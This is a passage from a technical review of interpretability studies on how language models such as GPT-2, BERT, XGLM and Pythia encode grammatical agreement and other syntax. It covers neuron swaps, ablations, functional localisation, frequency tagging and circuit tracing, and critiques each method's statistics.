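In GPT-2, when the verb comes right after its subject, the effects keep growing towards the top of the network. When anything separates them, even a single adverb, the effects peak in the word embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero at the top. Transformer-XL, a model built to use longer contexts, shows the same two patterns. In XLNet, which trained on many word orders of the same sentence, all six structures follow one pattern, with effects that approach zero in the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues infer that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement and XLNet has one.

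Some of this contrast probably comes from where the swap takes place. Vig and colleagues swapped values at the noun they had changed, and the agreement studies adopted their method. In "The athlete", the subject is the last token, so a swap in the top layer directly affects GPT-2's prediction of the verb. In "The kids gently", attention has to carry the subject's number from "kids" to "gently". No attention follows the last layer, so a swap there must have zero effect, however the model handles agreement. XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, even when the subject is adjacent, which would explain why its effects vanish at the top for every structure. BERT also predicts from a separate position, a mask token, yet a later study found different patterns in BERT for adjacent and separated subjects. The position of the swap is therefore unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

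In the two structures with an adjacent subject, the total effect ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 depending on model size, though larger models did not have larger effects. Adverbs between subject and verb increased the total effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while nouns reduced it. Single-neuron scores peaked lower when something separated subject and verb, so Finlayson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may involve fewer neurons. However, by the arithmetic above, sentences with adverbs had a larger total effect and smaller individual scores, which is what one would expect if more neurons were involved.

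They also found lower peaks in larger versions of GPT-2, and concluded that agreement is more distributed in larger models. But the lower peaks may only reflect the size of the residual stream, which has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 Small and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. A direction that has no special relation to the axes will be spread more thinly over 1,600 coordinates than over 768.

Swapping attention heads gave no consistent pattern. Attention may still matter, because these swaps, like those of Vig and colleagues, seem to have changed where a head attends but not what it copies. If the copied vector carries grammatical number, as Solinsky and Pakhomov propose, such swaps would miss it.

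### Which neurons the structures share

If a model had an abstract mechanism for agreement, the same neurons should have high scores in different structures. Finlayson and colleagues compared the top 5% of neurons in each layer for every pair of structures. They also estimated how similar a linguist would consider the structures, using features such as the number of words between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. In layer 21 of the 24 in GPT-2 Medium, more similar structures tended to share more of their top neurons.

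The resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers picked the layer where it was strongest for each model. They also doubled the weight of distance in their similarity scores after the first version gave some unintuitive results. XLNet fits the theory of a single mechanism poorly. Its effects followed the same pattern in every structure, but the structures shared fewer neurons than in the other two models.

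In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) added a control for word associations. "Police" makes "officer" likely, as "coaxial" does "cable", so a neuron that tracks familiar word pairs could look like an agreement neuron. They ranked neurons by their effects on such pairs and compared the top 30 with the top 30 for agreement. The two groups shared almost no neurons in either multilingual BERT or XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, though the agreement structures shared neurons with one another.

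The top neurons for a structure still depended partly on the particular words. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the set of top neurons for the same structure changed more than it would have if the neurons responded only to agreement. Different languages shared even fewer neurons. The overlap between English and French was above chance in XGLM but mostly not in multilingual BERT, and most of the agreement neurons in both models served only one language. Stańczak and colleagues had found strong overlap between languages with probes, so a property can evidently be read from the same neurons in two languages even when the model uses different ones to choose the verb.

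### Swapping growing sets

Mueller and colleagues also swapped many neurons at once, which avoids most of the problem with single scores. They ranked all neurons by indirect effect, swapped the top 96 or 128, and kept adding the next group until they had swapped every neuron. Swapping them all has the same result as changing the noun, so the last step always gives the total effect. The table shows how many neurons it took to reach that effect for simple English sentences like "The athlete investigates", and how many were in the set with the largest effect.

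| Model | Neurons | Needed for the total effect | Needed for the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9,984 | 1.0% (96) | 5.8% (576) |
| Multilingual BERT | 9,984 | 1.0% (96) | 8.7% (864) |
| XGLM | 25,600 | 4.5% (1,152) | 16.5% (4,224) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 25,600 | 17.5% (4,480) | 25.0% (6,400) |

BERT's total of 9,984 neurons is the same as in Durrani and colleagues' probing study, so the neurons here are again the coordinates of the word embeddings and of each layer's output, not MLP activations. Counted the same way, GPT-2 Medium and XGLM each have 25 × 1,024 neurons. The count therefore includes every coordinate of the residual stream 13 times for BERT and 25 times for the other two models.

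These percentages are not the smallest possible. Swapping only the subject's 1,024 embedding coordinates turns "athlete" into "athletes" before the first layer runs, and every later value follows from that. In GPT-2 Medium, swapping these 4% of the neurons therefore always produces the total effect, on any sentence. The ranking needed 17.5% because it orders neurons by their separate scores. A coordinate that scores high after one layer will probably score high after the next too, but swapping it a second time may add little.

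BERT's 1% has a different weakness. It was the first set tested, so the true figure could be much lower.

### Neurons that pull against agreement

In all four models, the largest effect of swapping neurons exceeded the total effect. For example, swapping the top quarter of GPT-2's neurons changed its preference more than changing the noun did. This can happen because the remaining neurons have the opposite influence.

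Suppose, for example, that 20 neurons each multiply y by 1.5 and 80 others each reduce it by about 4.55%. The 20 strong neurons multiply y by 3,325, and the other 80 reduce this to about 80. The total effect is again 79, but 11 of the strong neurons are enough to reach it. One could report that 11% of the neurons account for the whole effect, although all 100 influence the verb. If the weak neurons each reduced y by more, the total effect could be close to zero, and a single strong neuron would exceed it.

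In multilingual BERT, the total effect for simple agreement was about 0, while the best set of neurons had an effect of about 340. Reaching the total effect with 1% of the neurons was therefore almost meaningless. Mueller and colleagues argue that behavioural tests underestimate this model's sensitivity to syntax because many weak neurons, perhaps specialised in other things such as word associations, mask a smaller number of strong ones. They may be right, but the large effect comes from a mixture of singular and plural values that no real sentence produces, so it is only indirect evidence of what the neurons do when they all have their ordinary values.

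Comparisons between architectures are unreliable for the same reason. Total effects in models like BERT, which fill in a masked word, were often about a hundred times smaller than in models like GPT-2, and a smaller total effect takes fewer neurons to reach. Mueller and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the percentages across architectures. They base their claim that agreement is sparser in BERT-like models on the number of neurons needed for the largest effect. That measure can also be erratic. For Dutch, XGLM reached its total effect with the first 0.5% of its neurons but needed 37.5% to reach its largest effect.

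### Short range and long range

When a relative clause with a singular noun came between subject and verb, as in "The farmers that the parent loves confuse", the effect of the swaps in XGLM instead rose with almost every added group of neurons, up to the full set. Mueller and colleagues conclude that XGLM spreads information for long-range agreement over most of its neurons and uses fewer for short-range agreement.

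Lakretz and colleagues found the reverse in their LSTM, where two cells carried number across an attractor and the short-range code was distributed. One possible reason for the difference is that a transformer lacks the gates that may favour local codes in an LSTM. It keeps a separate vector for the subject and can attend to it when predicting the verb, so it doesn't have to store the number in one protected place.

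However, the two studies differ too much to compare directly. The LSTM experiment set cells to zero to find which ones were necessary. The XGLM experiment measured how far swapped values could shift a preference, in coordinates that the architecture gives little reason to treat as units. The "most neurons" result also depends on the order in which the neurons were ranked, since the 4% of XGLM's neurons that make up the subject's embedding would have produced the full effect across the relative clause too. The rising curve does show that almost no group of neurons worked against long-range agreement, whereas many worked against short-range agreement.

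### Learning the set and the values together

Ranking neurons by their separate scores is a poor way to find a small set that works well together. De Cao and colleagues instead search for the whole set at once, and their method found three or four cells that control agreement in the English LSTM. It learns a mask that selects which cells to overwrite. Because one cannot compute gradients for a choice between two options, the researchers let the mask take values between 0 and 1 during training and round them afterwards. A penalty discourages changes to the network's other predictions.

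When De Cao and colleagues overwrote cells only at the subject instead of at every word, overwriting five of the 1,300 cells reversed 88.8% of the choices. Neither of the two long-range number cells was among the five. The method changed a cell's output but not its stored content, so overwriting a memory cell's output at one word does not replace the memory. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the five cells instead set up the memory that other cells then hold. In five more LSTMs with different starting weights, overwriting an average of 4.7 cells reversed an average of 88.7% of the choices.

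These sets are far smaller than any in the transformer studies, but this method, unlike a swap, can set cells to any value. Most of the values it used at the subject were above 0.8 or below −0.8, close to the limits of −1 and 1 on a cell's output. A few cells at such extremes may have the same effect as many cells at ordinary values. The result shows that a handful of cells can control agreement in this LSTM, but it leaves open how many normally do.

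### Swapping MLP neurons

The percentages for GPT-2 and XGLM might have been quite different with other units and another scale. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses MLP activations and measures the gap G between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. A set of components is 50% sufficient if swapping it changes G by half as much as changing the subject does, and 50% necessary if setting the components to their averages removes half of G. On this scale, each of the 100 equal neurons in the earlier example would score 1%, and 50 of them would score 50%.

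In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of 8,192 MLP neurons each, the study identified candidate neurons mainly with a gradient-based method, then tested them by swapping and ablating them. Ten neurons at the subject, one attention head and eight neurons at the point of prediction were enough to produce most of the effect on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet". Swapping them moved G from 3.48 to −2.29, while fully changing the subject moves it to −3.48, so they were 83% sufficient. They were also 78% necessary. On the ratio scale of the older studies, the same swap would reach only about 30% of the total effect, because it corresponds to a factor of about 320 (e^5.77), compared with about 1,050 (e^6.96) for the full change.

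| Sentences | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| With a subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| With an object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Subject next to verb | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The researchers chose the components using sentences with prepositional phrases, but the same components also worked on the other sentences. They did slightly worse when the subject was next to the verb. So long-range agreement in this model does not depend on a more distributed set of neurons than short-range agreement, although it seemed to in XGLM. The ten neurons at the subject are strongly active for plural nouns, but about as active for singular nouns as for words that are not nouns. Some of the eight neurons at the point of prediction work against the correct verb, which confirms at the level of MLP activations that parts of a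 model can counteract agreement.

Another attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number, so the set is only part of the model's mechanism. The study left out the first MLP block at the subject because ablating it damaged the model too broadly, but that block may be where the model first detects that the noun is plural. The researchers also picked some candidates by hand, so a different procedure could find a different or smaller set.

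Pythia-1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M learned agreement within the first 2% of training, at first using many neurons at the subject. Over roughly the first half of training, the encoding generally became sparser, with fewer neurons needed for 50% necessity and sufficiency, while accuracy stayed about the same. In two of the smaller models, the number of neurons needed rose sharply again when training became unstable. The number of neurons involved in agreement therefore depends on the stage of training, and it can differ greatly between two models with equal accuracy.

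### Beyond agreement

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, swapped the outputs of attention heads and whole MLP blocks to study two other parts of syntax. One is the link between a word like "who" and the gap it fills. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is a complete sentence, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object. The other is the rule that words like "any" need a suitable context, such as an earlier "no" or "only".

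The same few attention heads in the early to middle layers mattered for gaps in all seven constructions tested, from questions to relative clauses. Constructions that are rarer in ordinary text came to use these heads more slowly. In Pythia-1B, embedded questions had reached their final pattern by training step 4,000, but sentences like "Who the dancer is listening to is you", which are about 15 times rarer, had not reached theirs by step 10,000. The components that mattered for "any" varied between constructions. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because the rule for "any" combines syntax with meaning differently in negations, conditions and superlatives.

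Because the swaps involved whole heads and blocks, a localised result here means few components, each containing many neurons. The results still show that agreement is a poor guide to the rest of syntax, since even at this coarse scale one rule has a shared mechanism and another does not.

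## Finding the units that respond to ungrammatical sentences

Most of the swapping experiments concern agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a simpler comparison to cover much more of grammar. They gave seven models the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP and looked for the units whose activity differed most between the two. This procedure, called functional localisation, comes from brain imaging.

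### From brain scans to language models

The exact location of the brain's language areas differs between people, so neuroscientists identify these areas by how they respond. They scan someone who is reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and keep the areas that are more active for the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models, using 240 12-word sentences and 240 lists of 12 made-up words from the brain studies. They counted each coordinate of a layer's output as one unit, so Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. They selected the units whose activation magnitude was most reliably larger for sentences than for lists, then ablated them.

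Averaged over ten models, accuracy on BLiMP was 82.7% before the ablation. It fell to 71.7% without the top 0.125% of units and to 58.7% without the top 1%. Ablating a random 1% lowered it only to 80.8%. In Gemma-2B, removing 46 units lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

These units affect far more than grammar. Without its top 1% of units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" mostly by repeating the word "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state cannot do any task presented in words. The selected units also responded to scrambled lists of real words and to grammatical sentences made of non-words, so the contrast between sentences and non-words selects for both vocabulary and syntax.

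### Sixty-seven kinds of error

BLiMP allows a narrower contrast, because both sentences of a pair consist of real words and differ in one detail. For each of the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded every residual-stream coordinate at the last token of each sentence, usually the full stop, and took its absolute value. They then computed Welch's t-statistic for each coordinate:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

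Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean magnitudes on the two kinds of sentence, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. A unit gets a high t if the difference is large compared with the random variation in the two means. The researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest t. If they subtracted the control mean from the other mean, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, these units are more active after grammatical sentences.

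To check that the selection of units did not depend on the particular sentences, the researchers split each phenomenon's 1,000 pairs in half and selected units separately on each half. The two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, with a median of 82%, whereas two random sets would overlap by 1%. As a control, the researchers took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap dropped to 1.03%, so the stable sets are not just units with unusually extreme values. In a stricter test, they divided the pairs into five groups of 200 and counted only units selected in all five. That overlap ranged from 21% to 84%.

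The relabelled control does not rule out every cue other than grammar. BLiMP has pairs like "Only Ann would ever complain" and "Even Ann would ever complain", where the second is ungrammatical. A unit that only distinguishes "only" from "even" would be selected on both halves of such data, and random relabelling would remove its advantage, just as it would for a unit that responds to grammar. The evidence is better for subject-verb agreement, because the units found with BLiMP overlapped more than chance with units found on three other sets of sentences, including Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia examples.

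### A stable set can be the tip of a wide pattern

The researchers fixed the 1% in advance, so it can't measure how localised the code is. They would have selected 768 of GPT2-XL's 76,800 units whether ten units reacted to an error or all of them did. They also counted each coordinate once per layer, so the 768 units could be 16 coordinates selected in all 48 layers, or almost half the coordinates in a single layer.

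Finding a stable top 1% doesn't show that a network has specialised units either. Suppose that a network has none, and that sensitivity to an error varies smoothly across all its units. Suppose also that the units' true t-values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 7, and that the choice of sentences adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% of units from two halves of the data would then overlap by about 79%, close to the median that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found. Yet more than three quarters of all units would have a true t above 2 or below −2. Relabelling the sentences would again reduce the overlap to 1%, because it removes the real difference for every unit.

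The overlaps show that the same units reliably have the largest responses, which is compatible with both a sparse and a distributed code. A plot of all the t-values would be more informative than the overlap of the top 1%. If a few units had very large t-values and most were near zero, the code would be sparse, at least on these axes. The researchers note that selecting a top percentage may miss more distributed representations, and that other axes might reveal structure that isn't visible in single coordinates. As with probes, a random rotation of the residual stream would be a useful control.

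### After the verb

It also matters when the units respond, because in all seven models the vector at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. In "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here", all activations are therefore identical up to and including "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb. Any difference at the end of the sentence arises after the model has received the wrong verb as input.

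A unit that encodes the plural subject at "cabinet" has the same value in both sentences, so comparing them gives no reason to select it. Taking absolute values also hides units that encode number by sign, like the cell in some of the Italian LSTMs that had positive values for plural and negative values for singular. If such a unit is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, its magnitude is always 1, and t is 0. The units selected for agreement are therefore more likely to respond to a mismatch between subject and verb than to encode the subject's number, and they should not be confused with cells 776 and 988 in the English LSTM.

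A coordinate may do several things, such as responding to errors at the full stop and helping to predict the verb at "cabinet". Ablation, which normally removes the coordinate at every token, can test whether it does both.

### What the models lose

For each phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the pairs to select units, then ablated those units and measured accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across all phenomena and models.

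| Units ablated | Loss with selected units (percentage points) | Loss with random units (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1%, set to a common average | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The selected units always matter more than random ones, but the loss in accuracy is modest. Models like these score about 83% on BLiMP, so falling to chance would mean losing about 33 points. The loss also varies widely between models. Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, while GPT2-XL, Llama, Falcon and Phi lost between 3.9 and 5.5, and DeepSeek lost 0.8. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points.

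As in other ablations, a small drop in performance could mean either that other units carry the same information or that the selected units contribute little to choosing the right word. Ablating more units should distinguish the two, because eventually too few units with the same information remain to compensate. But when 5% of units are ablated, random ablation does nearly as much damage as targeted ablation, so any effect specific to the targeted units is hard to separate from the general damage.

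The last row of the table is a weaker check than it seems. The researchers computed one average over all units in all layers and gave every ablated unit that value instead of its own average. In five of the seven models, the common average is almost zero, so this is nearly the same ablation as before. The much larger loss with random units probably comes mainly from GPT2-XL, whose average is often well away from zero, and perhaps from Gemma.

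Both localisation studies test GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B, and both ablate 1% of the same kind of unit. Ablating the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues lowered the models' BLiMP scores by 8.5 and 21.6 points respectively. Ablating the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected for each grammatical phenomenon lowered them by 4.1 and 12.7. Units chosen without any ungrammatical sentences therefore mattered more for the grammar test than units chosen for the phenomenon being tested, so damage on BLiMP is a poor sign that a unit is specifically syntactic. A better sign would be that ablating the units for agreement lowers accuracy on agreement but not on, say, the rule for "any", but Kryvosheieva and colleagues report the loss only on the phenomenon used to select the units.

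They also found no significant correlation across phenomena (0.16) between how stable a set of units was and how much removing it impaired the model. If the units that respond strongly to a violation were also needed for the rule, removing them might have done the most damage in the phenomena with the most stable sets.

The same method has failed worse outside grammar. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested units selected for arithmetic and for reasoning about other people's beliefs, in 11 language models and five models that also process images. Ablating the top 1% did not do significantly more damage than ablating random units or the 1% with the lowest scores. On one mathematics test, ablating the lowest-scoring units did the most damage. Ablating the units selected with arithmetic problems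 even harmed reasoning about beliefs more than ablating the units selected for that purpose. These contrasts were cruder than BLiMP's, and the one for beliefs used only ten stories per condition. Still, these results are a good reason not to infer a causal role from a high t-value alone.

Duan and colleagues (2025) used an index that measures specificity more directly. According to Kryvosheieva and colleagues, it compares how strongly a unit distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon with how strongly it does so for others. A unit that reacts equally to every kind of error would get a high t-value on each phenomenon but a low score on this index. Duan and colleagues tracked how highly selective units emerged over training, and found that ablating them raised the model's perplexity on grammatical sentences. This shows that the model uses the units, but the rise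 in perplexity could come from losing something other than the rule the units were selected for.

### Which phenomena share units

BLiMP groups its 67 phenomena into 12 categories based on linguistic theory. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the top 1% of units for all 2,211 pairs of phenomena to see whether phenomena in the same category share more units. The table gives the average overlap for some of the categories.

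| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girl … herself") | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Ellipsis | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Links between "who" and its gap | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Words like "any" | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Irregular forms | 4.3% | 5.7% |

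The top three categories are all forms of agreement. Their units overlap by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for phenomena that do not involve agreement. The researchers conclude that agreement is a real category inside the models, and that most other phenomena have their own units. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which they take as evidence against general-purpose syntax units.

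Some of the agreement result comes from how BLiMP is built, because its eight tests of determiner-noun agreement are close variants of each other. The two tests with the highest overlap, 86%, cover the same rule, one by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner. This similarity cannot explain the overlap between different kinds of agreement, so that overlap is better evidence for a shared mechanism. It also fits the earlier finding that different agreement structures share neurons with large swap effects.

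A control experiment that changed the meaning of sentences suggests that the shared units may be less specific to grammar than they seem. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the results were still grammatical. They then selected units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. Because this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, they conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to syntax. But 13.3% is close to the 15.3% overlap between pronoun agreement and the other kinds of agreement, and well above the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Swapping a word at random often makes a sentence odd, so some of the agreement units may respond to any unexpected word.

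Low overlaps are also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they appear. If the responses to two phenomena follow a bell curve across units, an overlap of 7% in the top 1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 across the whole network, and an overlap of 22% to about 0.65. Two phenomena could therefore share much of a distributed response even if most of their top 1% units differ. A unit that ranked just outside the top 1% for every phenomenon would be general, but it would never be counted. One unit in Gemma did reach the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena.

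Links between words like "who" and their gaps share only 13% of their units, but the same caution applies here. Kumon and Yanaka found that the same few attention heads matter for gaps in seven constructions. A shared head could add different vectors to the residual stream in different constructions, and so change different coordinates.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also searched the outputs of attention and MLP blocks separately, before the model adds them to the residual stream. The units for agreement were mostly in MLP outputs, while those for gaps, words like "any" and pronoun reference were mostly in attention outputs. The researchers suggest that MLPs handle local dependencies and attention handles distant ones. However, the subject's number can reach the verb only through attention, so the MLP units probably process number or detect a mismatch after attention has carried that information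 to the verb. These units are coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, not MLP activations.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for specialised syntactic components. It compares grammars whose rules depend on sentence structure with grammars whose rules depend on word order alone. It reports behavioural and causal evidence that models process the two with largely separate mechanisms, and that the components sensitive to structure are not tied to meaning. A model with such components could still use different coordinates for agreement, gaps and ellipsis.

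### Agreement across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the comparison in Gemma with 45 Russian and 38 Chinese phenomena. In Russian, pronoun-antecedent agreement and agreement within noun phrases again had high overlap. Kinds of Russian agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units with one another and 16% to 19% with other phenomena. This gap was smaller than in English.

The Chinese results are less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. The units for pronouns that must match in number overlapped by 32% across tests, but by only 2% with the units for other kinds of agreement. Chinese nouns also require a matching classifier, a small word that goes between a number and a noun, like "sheet" in "two sheets of paper". The units for classifiers overlapped with those for other agreement by 0.5%, less than the 1% expected by chance. The choice of classifier depends on meaning,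 such as an object's shape, so models may process it differently from English agreement. If so, the shared category looks more like a feature of languages with rich inflection than a general property of language models.

English agreement units overlapped with Russian ones by 10% on average and with Chinese ones by 2%. To test whether grammatical similarity explains the difference, the researchers selected units for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. The overlap between two languages ranged from zero, for example between Tamil and Breton, to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. For 57 of the languages, the researchers had complete descriptions of the grammar, covering features such as word order. Across 1,586 pairs of these languages, those with more similar grammars tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

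Shared tokens, rather than similar grammar, may be the cause. Serbo-Croatian and Czech are related languages with many similar words and endings, so their sentences will often share tokens. The study does not separate this effect from that of grammatical similarity. Comparing related languages written in different scripts, or unrelated languages with similar grammars, would help to do so. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁸³, is also calculated as if the language pairs were independent, although each language appears in dozens of them.

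### Neurons that follow the rhythm of phrases

Comparing a model's responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences shows how it reacts to errors, while frequency tagging looks for neurons that follow the structure of correct sentences. In the original brain experiments, people heard four one-syllable words per second. Every two words formed a phrase and every four a sentence, so activity repeating twice per second (2 Hz) matched the phrases and activity repeating once per second (1 Hz) matched the sentences.

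An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, applied the method to six language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They joined many sentences with the same structure as "old friends bring gifts" into one long text and recorded each MLP activation at each word, treating the model as if it read four words per second. A Fourier transform then measures how strongly the activation repeats at each frequency. The table shows the result for three simple patterns that repeat in every sentence.

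| Activation at the four words | Strength at 1 Hz | Strength at 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

If every sentence begins with an adjective, a neuron that responds only to adjectives will produce peaks at both frequencies without encoding any phrases. An and colleagues compared each neuron's response to the original sentences with its response to sentences with shuffled words. Shuffling removes the phrases, but it also stops adjectives from recurring at every fourth word, so the adjective neuron would lose its peaks too and pass the test. Excluding it would require sentences with the same phrase boundaries but varying parts of speech.

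The neurons with a statistically significant rhythm were spread almost evenly over all layers. The researchers then narrowed them down to those whose difference from the shuffled text was at least two standard deviations above the mean. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can be that far above its mean, and in a bell curve only about 2% are, so this threshold, like the fixed 1%, guarantees a fairly small set. The even spread before the cut is arguably more informative, and it suggests that the response is widely distributed.

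Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, applied frequency tagging to versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 trained on Chinese. They selected 1,337 units in the Llama 2 model and 1,681 in the Llama 3 model, or 0.39% and 0.37% of the total. These percentages imply totals of about 343,000 and 454,000 units, close to the number of MLP neurons in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions, so the units are probably MLP activations. In a linear regression, the selected units' activity tracked the depth of the syntactic structure even after the researchers controlled for length in tokens, which frequency tagging alone does not do.

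Ablating the selected units reduced accuracy on a Chinese reading-comprehension test towards chance, while ablating random units from the same layers had no significant effect. Matching the layers makes this a fairer control than choosing random units from anywhere in the network. Yang and colleagues also multiplied the units' activations by various factors, and Llama 2's scores improved within a narrow range of these factors. They conclude that hierarchical processing relies disproportionately on a few components within a broadly distributed representation. The ablation shows that the models depend heavily on these units for reading comprehension, but that task requires vocabulary, memory and general knowledge as well as syntax, and a model that could no longer process Chinese at all would also score at chance. Testing the ablated models on minimal pairs for Chinese syntax, and on a task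 that requires little syntax, would show whether the damage is specific to sentence structure.

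## Tracing agreement circuits through neurons and learned features

Ablations and swaps change a few neurons and let the rest of the model run normally. Circuit tracing adds the opposite test, which keeps a small set of components, sets all the others to their average values, and checks whether the model can still produce the correct verb. The set and the connections within it are called a circuit. The size of an agreement circuit depends heavily on the components used to build it. In one study, it took tens of thousands of neurons to account for half of a model's preference for the correct verb, while in another, about 200 accounted for nearly all of a larger model's preference.

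### How to find and score a circuit

Researchers first choose a measure of agreement, usually the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They then estimate how much each node affects this difference, where a node might be one neuron at one token. The exact method is to give the node its value from a matched sentence and run the model again, but a large model would need millions of runs for a single sentence. A cheaper estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the logit difference for every node at once:

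estimated effect = (value on the matched sentence − value on the original) × gradient

The estimate can be badly wrong if the effect is not proportional to the change. Suppose a later step limits a node's value to between −1 and 1, and the node goes from 2 to −2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although the swap changes the limited value from 1 to −1. A slower method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. The gradient is 1 between −1 and 1, which is half of the range, and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.5. The estimate is then −4 × 0.5 = −2, which matches the actual change.

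The k nodes with the largest effects form the circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score it by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(circuit) is the average logit difference when only the circuit's nodes keep their normal values, and m(nothing) is the difference when every node is set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's nodes set to their averages and all others unchanged. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3.3 for the circuit alone, 1.2 for the model without the circuit and 0.5 for the fully averaged model, then faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. A faithfulness of 0.5 would mean a logit difference of 2.25, which still favours the correct verb.

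Completeness can detect backups. If two neurons back each other up, either one alone has a faithfulness of 1, but removing it changes nothing, so its completeness is also 1.

Neurons that work against agreement can distort both scores, just as they can distort the results of swaps. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the logit difference, six others each subtract 1, and averaging a neuron removes its effect. Four of the positive neurons then add up to 4, the same as the full model's difference, and the other twelve add up to 0. The circuit of four gets perfect scores, although all sixteen neurons influence the verb.

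### Learned features in place of neurons

Marks and colleagues wanted circuits that people could read. Single neurons are often unsuitable because they respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect if the model stores features in superposition. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

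x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

The directions v and the constant vector b are the same for every input. The SAE computes the non-negative feature activations f from x. Training reduces the squared length of the error, and a penalty on the f values or a threshold keeps most of them at zero. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the vectors have coordinates. For Gemma 2 2B, they used existing dictionaries with eight times as many.

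Suppose plural subjects shift the activity of two neurons along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The code for grammatical number is then distributed over both neurons. An SAE that has learned this direction represents the activity (1.2, 1.6) as a single feature with activation f = 2. A small circuit of features is therefore evidence that the model uses few directions, but each direction may involve many neurons.

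Marks and colleagues adapted four kinds of sentence from Finlayson and colleagues' study, in which the verb comes directly after its subject, inside a relative clause, after a relative clause or after a prepositional phrase. The table gives the approximate size of the circuits, counting each unit separately at each token.

| Model | Features needed for most of the effect | Neurons needed for half of the effect |
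|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 100 | 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 50,000 |

Averaging out a few features was enough to eliminate agreement, but the same result took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The comparison somewhat favours feature circuits over neuron circuits. SAEs reproduce activity imperfectly, so the researchers included the error at each location as an extra node. Each error node is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than one neuron. The feature circuits performed much worse without the error nodes of the residual stream. The researchers also evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early components mostly process particular words and the test sentences contained different words from the training sentences.

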